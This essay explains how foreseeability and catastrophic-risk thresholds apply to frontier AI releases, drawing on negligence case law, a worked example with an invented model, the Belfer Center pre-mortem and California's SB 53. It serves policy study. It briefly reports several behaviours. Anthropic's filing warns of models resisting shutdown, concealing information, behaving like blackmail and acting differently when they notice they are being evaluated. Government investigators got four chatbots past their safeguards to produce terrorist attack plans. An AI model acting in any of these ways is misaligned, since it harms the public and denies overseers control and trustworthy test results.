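# Foreseeable catastrophic harm from AI releases and how thresholds for it are set

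## What foreseeable harm, catastrophic harm and a threshold mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies release these models by making them available to outsiders through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Since about 2023, leading developers have published policies on what they will check before a release, and legislators have begun to write rules. The worry is that a model might cause a disaster, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or by escaping human control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul committed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. California's SB 53, which became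 law in September 2025, concerns any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model could contribute to roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

"Foreseeable" is a word from accident law, and it covers a good deal that is unlikely.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges and juries weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it could have been and how hard it would have been to prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote this as an inequality. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a billion-dollar loss, the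 expected loss is $100,000, so a company that could have removed the risk for $50,000 but didn't was careless, even though the loss almost certainly wouldn't have happened. The modern American restatement of the rule uses the phrases "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity". *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that this ties both numbers to what a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a study of how American negligence law should treat AI agents, adds that courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

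Harm can be legally foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen, as long as that kind of harm was foreseeable. A leading British case is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole unattended under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and paraffin vapour exploded, burning him severely. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason. The Lords allowed it because a child playing with a lamp could foreseeably be burned, even if the burns were worse than anyone would have guessed.

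American courts mostly take the same approach when they decide whether someone was careless. But Abungu notes that the jury must later decide whether the harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness, and a claim can still fail at that stage if the chain of events was too unexpected. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how specifically one describes the harm. A victim's lawyer will say the developer should have expected a cyberattack, while the developer's lawyer will say nobody could have expected this model to find this flaw in this way.

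The harm also has to come from the danger that made the conduct careless. In the textbook example, which Zipursky discusses, a father hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. It was foreseeable that the child would drop the gun, but the father was careless because the gun might fire, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much.

A harm does not have to be very probable to be foreseeable. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Furnace oil is extremely hard to light on open water, but two days later it caught fire, probably from hot metal thrown off by welding, and damaged two ships under repair. The trial judge thought the chance of fire was too remote to be reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council, the appeal court in London, disagreed. It held in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co.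 (Wagon Mound No. 2)* that a risk is foreseeable if it would occur to a reasonable person in the defendant's position and that person would not dismiss it as far-fetched. A competent ship's engineer would have known that fire was possible, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

The same judgment recounts an earlier English case about a cricket ball. Batsmen had hit balls out of a ground onto a quiet road about six times in 28 years, and one struck a woman standing there. That was plainly foreseeable too, but the chance was tiny, and the House of Lords held that a reasonable person could have left things as they were. A far-fetched risk that is merely conceivable calls for no precautions, but a foreseeable risk has to be weighed against the burden of preventing it, however improbable it is. Its probability affects how much precaution is justified.

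Another owner had sued over the Sydney fire and lost, because the court in that case found that the defendant had no reason to know the oil could burn on water. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on what the defendant had reason to know, and AI developers have put a great deal of what they know in writing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that experts' warnings of serious misuse, and the companies' own acknowledgements of it, help to show that such misuse is foreseeable. The paper adds that foreseeability may not always be enough for liability, because some courts have shielded gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse and might do the same for AI companies.

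A developer might argue that nobody can predict what a neural network will do, but the manhole case suggests that this is a weak excuse. A company can foresee that a model good at breaking into computers may help a criminal, without knowing how the model does it. Abungu also argues that developers chose hard-to-predict designs for their performance and should not benefit from the result. That probably overstates how much choice they had, since simpler designs cannot do what frontier models do.

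Negligence law mostly applies after harm has happened, and it works badly for the largest harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid a harm several times larger than its assets. This is a large part of the case for setting limits in advance.

### Four kinds of threshold

Laws and company policies use four sorts of limit, and they measure quite different things.

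| Threshold | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How bad an event must be to count as catastrophic | $1 billion in damage |
| Risk | The highest acceptable probability of that harm | A rise of half a percentage point in the yearly chance |
| Capability | What a model can do that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt | Taking an ordinary criminal through a full network break-in |
| Compute | The amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply | 10^26 operations |

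Harm thresholds vary widely. SB 53 sets its threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. A developer that used only Chin's definition could ignore an attack that killed ten thousand people.

A risk threshold includes a harm threshold because it pairs a severity with a probability. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the right foundation in principle because they refer directly to what people care about. Developers can count compute and forecast it early in development, but it is a crude guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to risk.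 Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

The *Issue Brief* on capability thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a threshold as the point at which a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold does not amount to a ban on the model.

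### From a harm to a release decision

To see how these limits connect, suppose a company has trained a model named Tern and wants to sell access to it over the internet.

The company starts by choosing the harms it wants to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's list, which includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Tern's developer picks a single cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. The developer then writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how Tern could lead to that harm. Chin breaks such accounts into a hazard, an event and a consequence. Here the hazard is a model that is good at breaking into networks, the event is a criminal group's entry into a water utility's control systems, and the consequence is a region without clean water for weeks. In between,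 the group has to get access to Tern, get past its refusals and the utility's defences, and do lasting damage before the staff can restore service.

Security experts tell the developer that most criminal groups today fail at the break-in step because they lack the skill. The developer therefore sets the capability threshold at that step. Tern crosses it if it can take a group of ordinary ability through a complete break-in at a well-defended company.

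Capability evaluations come next. They test whether the model can do the thing in question. Testers have Tern attack practice networks, and if it completes a realistic break-in, they know it has the capability. A failure tells them much less. It may mean that Tern can't do it, or that Tern needs better instructions, more time or extra software, all of which a determined criminal would supply. Even after twenty independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be enough for an attacker who can try again every day.

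Ruling a capability out takes many attempts by people who are really trying to make the model succeed. Until the developer has done this, it has not shown whether Tern has the capability, and its policy needs a rule for this situation. A cautious company will act as though Tern had crossed the threshold and add safeguards before release. A less cautious one will wait for proof that Tern has the capability, and may release it at once on the same test results.

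Say Tern completes some of the break-ins. The developer trains it to refuse such requests, checks who its customers are, watches for suspicious use and protects the weights against theft. It must then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 criminal groups can already mount such an attack, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in a given year. That makes about a 2% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack without Tern. Tern with no safeguards would make another 40 groups capable of the attack and raise the chance to about 6%. If the safeguards stop nine in ten of those 40 groups, four remain and the chance is about 2.4%. The developer decided in advance to accept a rise of up to half a percentage point, so it releases Tern, which adds about 0.4 points.

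Suppose instead that the safeguards stop only eight in ten. Tern then adds 0.8 points, and the company should hold it back. Beforehand, nobody can tell eight in ten from nine in ten with much confidence, or count the criminal groups. This is the main reason most policies use capability as a stand-in for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, that rare and enormous events are hard to estimate in any field, and that companies know their models while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies (experiments on how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task) into a coherent picture. Companies can at least run capability tests, and capability thresholds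 are the most common approach in their frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The shortcut leaves out several factors that affect the risk. If the developer published Tern's weights for anyone to download, users could remove the refusals and nobody would be monitoring them. In the same calculation, the added risk would rise from 0.4 points to about 4, with no change in what Tern can do. If water utilities improved their defences and halved each group's chance of success, every figure would halve. The risk also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack.

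Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Neglecting likelihood can also make them too lax. A weaker model that helps only ten more groups might fall below the threshold and be released with open weights and no safeguards. It would add a percentage point to the risk, more than twice what Tern adds with its safeguards.

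### Marginal risk

Those 0.4 points are Tern's marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what already exists. This resembles the "but for" test that lawyers use for causation, which depends on whether the harm would have happened without the model. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an old danger such as cyberattacks, provided that the company states the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

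Marginal risk comes up most in arguments over open-weight models. If such a model only does what cheap, accessible tools already can, its release adds little risk, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The same work finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those tools. Without that comparison, the claim that people can already do what a model enables is unsupported.

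Choosing a baseline is hard. It could be the world without current AI systems or the world with them, and in the second case a company might or might not count its own earlier models. Suppose each developer measures from the day of its own release. Tern raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack from 2% to 2.4%, and each later release adds another 0.4 percentage points. After ten such releases the chance is 6%, a level that Tern's developer would have refused to reach in one step, yet every company has stayed within its limit. The problem gets worse if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, because each can then justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless too.

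A fixed baseline, such as the world before any model had the capability, would capture the cumulative rise in risk. But if ten companies already sell models with that capability, an eleventh would have to hold back its own, even though releasing it would add almost no risk. I don't see a good way to resolve this, and a policy that relies on marginal risk without naming its baseline leaves the problem unsolved.

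A comparison made on release day also goes out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025. If users can get around such a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training by outsiders can weaken the safeguards again. The framework recommends repeating the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training, tools or form of release. When the weights are open, outsiders make many of those changes, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

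## The critics' case that disaster is foreseeable: the Belfer Center pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people imagine that a project has already failed and work backwards to the likely causes. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Casper and several co-authors suppose that terrorists will carry out a large attack with the help of an AI model. They then look for mistakes by developers, distributors (such as websites that host open-weight models) and governments that could contribute to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen, and two hypothetical scenarios to illustrate it.

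In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the team hopes to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to make the debate afterwards better informed so that nobody can repeat the attack. They define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from existing AI laws. The thresholds are low by the standards of the field, and terrorists have exceeded them with ordinary explosives, such as the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

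As in the manhole case, critics need only show that the kind of attack is recognisable now and that somebody could do something about it, without predicting details such as who will attack or where. Naming the mistakes in advance also makes it harder for a developer to argue later that it had no reason to know.

### Which attacks, and with which models

Casper told Pazzanese that the ways AI could cause a lot of harm are fairly easy to predict. Companies' tests and government institutes in the United States and Britain concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. That focus is evidence of what informed people worry about, not of what terrorists will do.

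Terrorists have mostly preferred cheap, reliable weapons such as guns and bombs. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, AI's effect on terrorism is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Propaganda and recruitment will probably be among terrorists' most important uses of AI.

Juelich, one of Casper's co-authors, has collected evidence that supports the same conclusion. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they began using AI years ago. It also cites a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The office's investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings in American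 cities and strikes on the electrical grid.

The first AI-enabled attack to pass 50 deaths could well be a bombing. That would count against the expectation that the danger lies in biology, chemistry and hacking, though not against the nine predictions, which cover only those three kinds of attack. This omission matters for release policy because a company that tested only for those three could miss the likelier disaster. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI companies treat conventional attacks as similarly important and hire people who understand them.

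Casper also predicts in the interview that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with poor safeguards. The reasoning is that a developer can cut off dangerous users of a closed model but loses that control once it publishes the weights.

There is some evidence that many models have poor safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists using the internet, built a test of simple, single questions about terrorist operations. Three in five models failed it, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Single questions are an easy test for a safeguard because a determined attacker would rephrase and try again.

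An attack that relied on a well-protected closed model would refute the prediction. But after an attack with 60 dead, almost everyone would say that the model had poor safeguards and cite the attack as proof, so the prediction could not fail. To make it testable, somebody independent would have to grade each model's safeguards beforehand, perhaps by how many hours skilled testers need to get past them. People would also disagree about how to count an attack that used stolen weights, because a closed model behaves like an open one once thieves have it.

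Casper gave no date for either prediction in the interview, so ten years without a major attack would not refute them, though it should make people less worried. There can be only one first attack, so even a correct prediction about it would be weaker evidence than a long record of correct forecasts.

### The cost of holding models back

If open-weight models are half of the problem, developers could stop releasing the most capable ones, but that would also mean losing their benefits. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that such models spread power and influence more widely and make a lot of safety research possible, and that it is hard to overstate how beneficial this is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, also credits them with enabling breakthrough research. It finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced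 model openly.

In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took this as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert also read reports of overstretched cyber responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were being drawn in to patch the internet. These defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, and withholding a model keeps it from them too, unless the developer can give them access separately.

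The *Breaking Defense* article warns that a major AI-enabled attack could bring heavy-handed regulation, including restrictions on distributing models, so anyone who values open models has a reason to prevent the first disaster. Tech Against Terrorism wants better evaluation and controls at the point of distribution, and explicitly does not want a ban. That seems sensible for models with modest capabilities. It would be far too weak for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a hosting site that takes down a file cannot delete the copies people already have.

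### Whether terrorists need AI at all

Sceptics can fairly reply that much of this harm is already possible without AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the same attack to argue that a similar group could do far more damage with a model's guidance, because the model would supply expertise that the group lacks. As evidence it cites AI systems that beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

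Answering questions well is only part of what an attacker would need, and laboratory work can fail for reasons that no written test covers. Similarly, a viable terrorism plan from the Government Accountability Office's test shows that the safeguards failed, but it shows uplift only if the same person could not have found an equally good plan elsewhere.

A more careful version of the critics' case calculates expected harm by multiplying three numbers: how many groups attempt an attack, what share succeed, and how much damage each success does. AI can raise any of the three, and modest increases compound. If each rises by half, expected harm more than triples (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4).

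*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses these three quantities to study how wars other than those between great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism. It judges it "likely or probable" that more such wars would raise the expected harm, partly because AI capabilities would spread and help attackers plan. This judgement is firmest for the success rate, and the paper stresses that the true effect could be lower or much higher, particularly for biological attacks.

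Terrorists have killed many people without AI, as the sceptics say, but that doesn't show how much more harm they could do with it. Broekaret and Clarke, two terrorism researchers writing for the Hudson Institute, reject both talk of pandemonium and naive optimism. They note that extremists have already used AI for planning as well as propaganda. They think tools that make planning easier are especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both are so decentralised. A lone sympathiser with no trainer has more to gain from a chatbot than a state-sponsored cell does.

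### How much a scenario can prove

Vivid stories about future attacks are hard to check. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, criticised policymakers for using fictional scenarios to predict what AI and other new technologies would do. They objected in particular to abandoning probabilities when the future looks too uncertain. Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If an imagined attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of going to plan, the chance that all five do is only about one in three.

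Scenarios can also misdirect attention. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. One example Lawson gives is a House Intelligence Committee report that warned of "Black Swan" AI risks. The phrase usually means an event that nobody saw coming, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the disaster is foreseeable.

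The political scientist Daniel Carpenter answers the charge of speculation with a precedent from insurance. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describes how this could work. One group writes and refines catastrophic scenarios, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The paper calls this "dark speculation" and proposes it as a remedy for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which would rule out any disaster that has never happened.

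An underwriter's price for an AI-enabled epidemic doesn't show that the scenario is realistic, because there are no past cases to compare the estimate with, as there are for terrorism. But a rough estimate may be enough to make a decision. Under Learned Hand's rule, a filter that costs $500,000 is justified if it lowers the chance of a billion-dollar attack by one in two thousand. A delay that costs the company $500 million would have to lower that chance by 50 percentage points, and no hypothetical scenario could support such a large estimate. If the harm is a trillion-dollar pandemic, a reduction of one in two thousand is enough to justify the delay.

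The pre-mortem's scenarios are therefore good for finding cheap, overlooked precautions. They can justify an expensive one only if the harm is enormous, and then the argument depends on a very small probability that nobody knows how to measure.

### What Anthropic told investors

Critics can also quote the companies. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly filed to sell shares on the stock market. American law requires companies that do this to describe the main risks to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also lists the usual risks and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, Facebook's owner, according to Mills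 (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Critics argue from these warnings that a company cannot call a disaster unforeseeable after describing it in a legal document. This is a strong reply to the excuse that catastrophe was too far-fetched to consider, but it is much weaker as proof that a particular harm was foreseeable.

Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented model from the previous section, had warned investors in its prospectus that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and a criminal group then used Tern to cut off a region's water. The warning would cover that attack, but it would equally cover a pandemic or a machine uprising, and the only precaution it suggests is not building the model. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. An internal test report showing that Tern had completed a full network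 break-in would be far more damaging to the developer than anything in the prospectus.

In a draft of its prospectus, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic gives more specific warnings about models that try to resist being shut down, conceal information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It also admits that models may notice when the company is evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This limitation matters more for a release decision than the warning about existential risks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A developer that knows this has reason to distrust a clean result and to keep monitoring the model after release.

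The draft adds that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, once they have caused significant safety incidents. A lawyer for the company could call this an honest admission that nobody can foresee what a model will do. A lawyer for the victims would answer that the company knew its tests could miss something dangerous and released the model anyway. The manhole case favours the victims if the harm was of a familiar kind, such as a cyberattack, but the company has the better argument if nobody had described that kind of harm.

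There are two reasons to discount such warnings. First, investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Second, the warnings serve as marketing. Saying that a technology could threaten humanity also tells people how powerful it is, and Anthropic has built its reputation on being the careful company. The same draft expresses the belief that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

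The marketing explanation does not fit the whole history. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which set out to forecast and prevent misuse several years before the company existed. The draft prospectus also contains admissions that make poor advertising, for example that the returns on safety spending are unclear. A company's motive for warning about a risk makes little difference to whether it had thought of that risk. But a warning written to impress customers is weak evidence that the risk is real, and independent tests are better evidence of that than any prospectus.

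Treating warnings as admissions could also encourage companies to keep quiet, which would leave the public with less information. But silence would not help a developer much once its competitors, its own researchers and the Belfer Center had all described the danger, because liability can depend on what a company should have known as well as what it wrote down.

### Harm to users and harm to the public

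Lawsuits against OpenAI by users and their families concern a different kind of harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that the company failed to warn users of the danger. Later suits by other users and families allege that the chatbot also reinforced delusions. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

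These alleged harms happen to one person at a time, which makes them easier to foresee. If a chatbot had 500 million users and a one-in-ten-million chance each year of contributing to a given user's death, it would contribute to about 50 deaths a year. Families complain, journalists investigate, and the company can search its own records for similar conversations. After a year or two, the company has a measured rate, which nobody has for an AI-enabled epidemic. Proving that the chatbot caused any one death may still be difficult, since the person might have died without it.

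Yet those 50 deaths would not count as a major event under the Belfer definition, which covers only terrorist incidents. A company could stay well below every catastrophic threshold while its product killed more people each year than an attack the thresholds are meant to prevent. Staying below the thresholds therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, though this is no argument against having them.

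Clearer warnings would have helped OpenAI defend itself against Raine's parents, who accuse it of failing to warn, but in the argument about catastrophe, a clear warning is evidence against the company that gave it. A user who reads a warning can decide not to use the product, or to keep it away from a child. A warning addressed to Anthropic's shareholders does not protect someone who lives downstream of a sabotaged water plant and may never have used the model.

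## California's SB 53 and its definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic wrote its warnings for investors, but the law requires the largest AI developers to write for the public as well. Most of its duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", so small differences in wording change which dangers a company must plan for and report.

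### From SB 1047 to the figure of 50

The definition developed from SB 1047, a much tougher bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could "cause or materially enable a critical harm", as LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* summarizes it. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, without specifying a number, or at least $500 million in damage. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

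Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also called for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended more transparency and advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

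A month later Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing, to carry out those recommendations. The July draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The only known explanation of the numbers is in an analysis of that draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which says the high threshold captures "only the most dire situations". That explains why the number is high, but not why legislators chose 100 instead of 30 or 500. By September the figure was 50. The committee's second analysis (2025) lists the changes made to the bill but gives no reason for this one, or for the figure of $1 billion.

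Halving the number of casualties made the definition broader, but other changes over the same two months made it narrower.

| | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Events that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
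| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if the theft leads to death or injury |

The committee describes these and other cuts as a response to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The bill lost the independent audits that an intermediate version would have required from 2030, and its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

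The July draft would also have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The enacted law has no such requirement.

### The definition, element by element

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a sufficiently large loss. The loss must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the law. The enacted text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

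Legislators defined neither "foreseeable" nor "material". If courts interpret "foreseeable" as they do in negligence law, it will include unlikely events such as the harbour fire. "Material" presumably excludes some of those events, since otherwise it would add nothing, but the law attaches no probability to it. SB 53 therefore has a threshold for harm but none for risk. Tern, the invented model from the first section, added 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. Its developer could call one chance in 250 immaterial. A state lawyer could reply that this is an expected loss of $4 million a year, borne by people who never agreed to it.

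A model can "materially contribute" without being the only or main cause. It would probably meet this standard if it solved a problem that a terrorist group's own chemist could not. The contribution can come through "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the definition also covers models that are stolen from a company's servers or never released.

SB 53 doesn't define "single incident" either. A similar ambiguity led to litigation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether the two plane strikes were one insured event or two. The answer differed between policies. A computer worm that spreads through 400 hospitals in three weeks is probably one incident because it has one origin, but four poisonings in four cities on the same morning are harder to classify.

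The list of conduct restricts the law more than the casualty figure does. A model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

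Helping someone plan a truck bombing is not among the acts listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people die. Government Accountability Office investigators obtained this kind of plan from four leading chatbots, so the most likely kind of AI-enabled mass killing may fall outside the definition.

Oddly, the enacted law could exclude a cyberattack because the criminals supervised the model closely. Tern's developer worried about a criminal group using the model to break into a water utility. Under the July draft, it was enough for Tern to assist, but the enacted law requires Tern to act with no meaningful human oversight. The attack would fall within the definition if the group set Tern a target and left it to work alone, but might not if the group supervised every step. More attacks will qualify as models do more of the work by themselves. But the requirement makes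 sense only if the legislature meant to regulate autonomous machines and leave human hackers to the criminal law, and the committee's analysis doesn't explain the change.

The definition has four exclusions. It doesn't cover risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, presumably to protect military and intelligence uses. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model didn't materially contribute, though the main test already rules that out. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

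The exclusion for public information is a marginal-risk test, meaning that it considers only the risk a model adds to a specified baseline. A developer can compare its model with libraries and search engines but not with a competitor's chatbot, so it cannot excuse dangerous information from a new model by pointing out that an earlier model already provided it. The law sets no similar baseline for what a model does on its own.

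### Four invented events

Suppose that Tern's training used enough computation to make it a frontier model under the law, and that its developer's tests had shown a risk of each kind of harm below.

In the first event, an extremist group gets expert help from Tern with a chemical weapon and kills 60 people in one release. The definition clearly covers this, because more than 50 people died in a single incident and Tern contributed in one of the ways the definition lists.

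Now suppose six strangers each get the same help, and each kills ten people in a different city over a year. The toll is again 60, but no single incident comes near 50 deaths, so the definition doesn't cover it. If one group had planned all six attacks, the July draft would have counted them together as a scheme. Under the enacted wording, the state would have to make the weak argument that the group's year-long campaign was a single incident. Even the July draft might not have counted the attacks together if the attackers' only connection was the model.

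The third event is a cyberattack in which Tern, running with no human oversight, breaks into a payments network and freezes it for five days. Shops lose $3 billion in sales and the network's owner loses $8 billion in market value, but Tern steals no money and destroys no data. The law's list of conduct includes this kind of attack. However, the law excludes the fall in market value, and lost sales are probably not "damage to, or loss of, property", although the law defines property to include intangible things. A lawyer for the state could try to count the cost of repairing the network, but that would be far less than $1 billion. If Tern had wiped the network's records instead, the lost data might have counted, even if the shops had lost the same amount from the interruption.

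Finally, if everything the group learned from Tern in the chemical attack example appeared in an ordinary textbook, the exclusion for public information would apply, and the attack would fall outside the definition despite its 60 deaths. Real cases would be less clear, since Tern might have gathered its answer from 40 separate papers or corrected the group's mistakes as they worked. The committee argues in its September analysis that a frontier model differs from a search engine because it can put the pieces together and guide the user. On that view, each fact could be public while the help as a whole was not available in "substantially similar form". A court would have to decide how much organising and correcting makes the form different, and uplift studies would be the main evidence.

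### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards in response. Other topics include how the company protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of models.

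Each company sets those capability thresholds itself. Tern's developer set its threshold at a complete break-in at a well-defended company. A competitor could set its own at a successful attack on a national power grid, get the same test results and release its model with no extra safeguards. Both would comply with SB 53, as long as each had described its threshold and kept to it. Anthropic and OpenAI already use different categories and thresholds.

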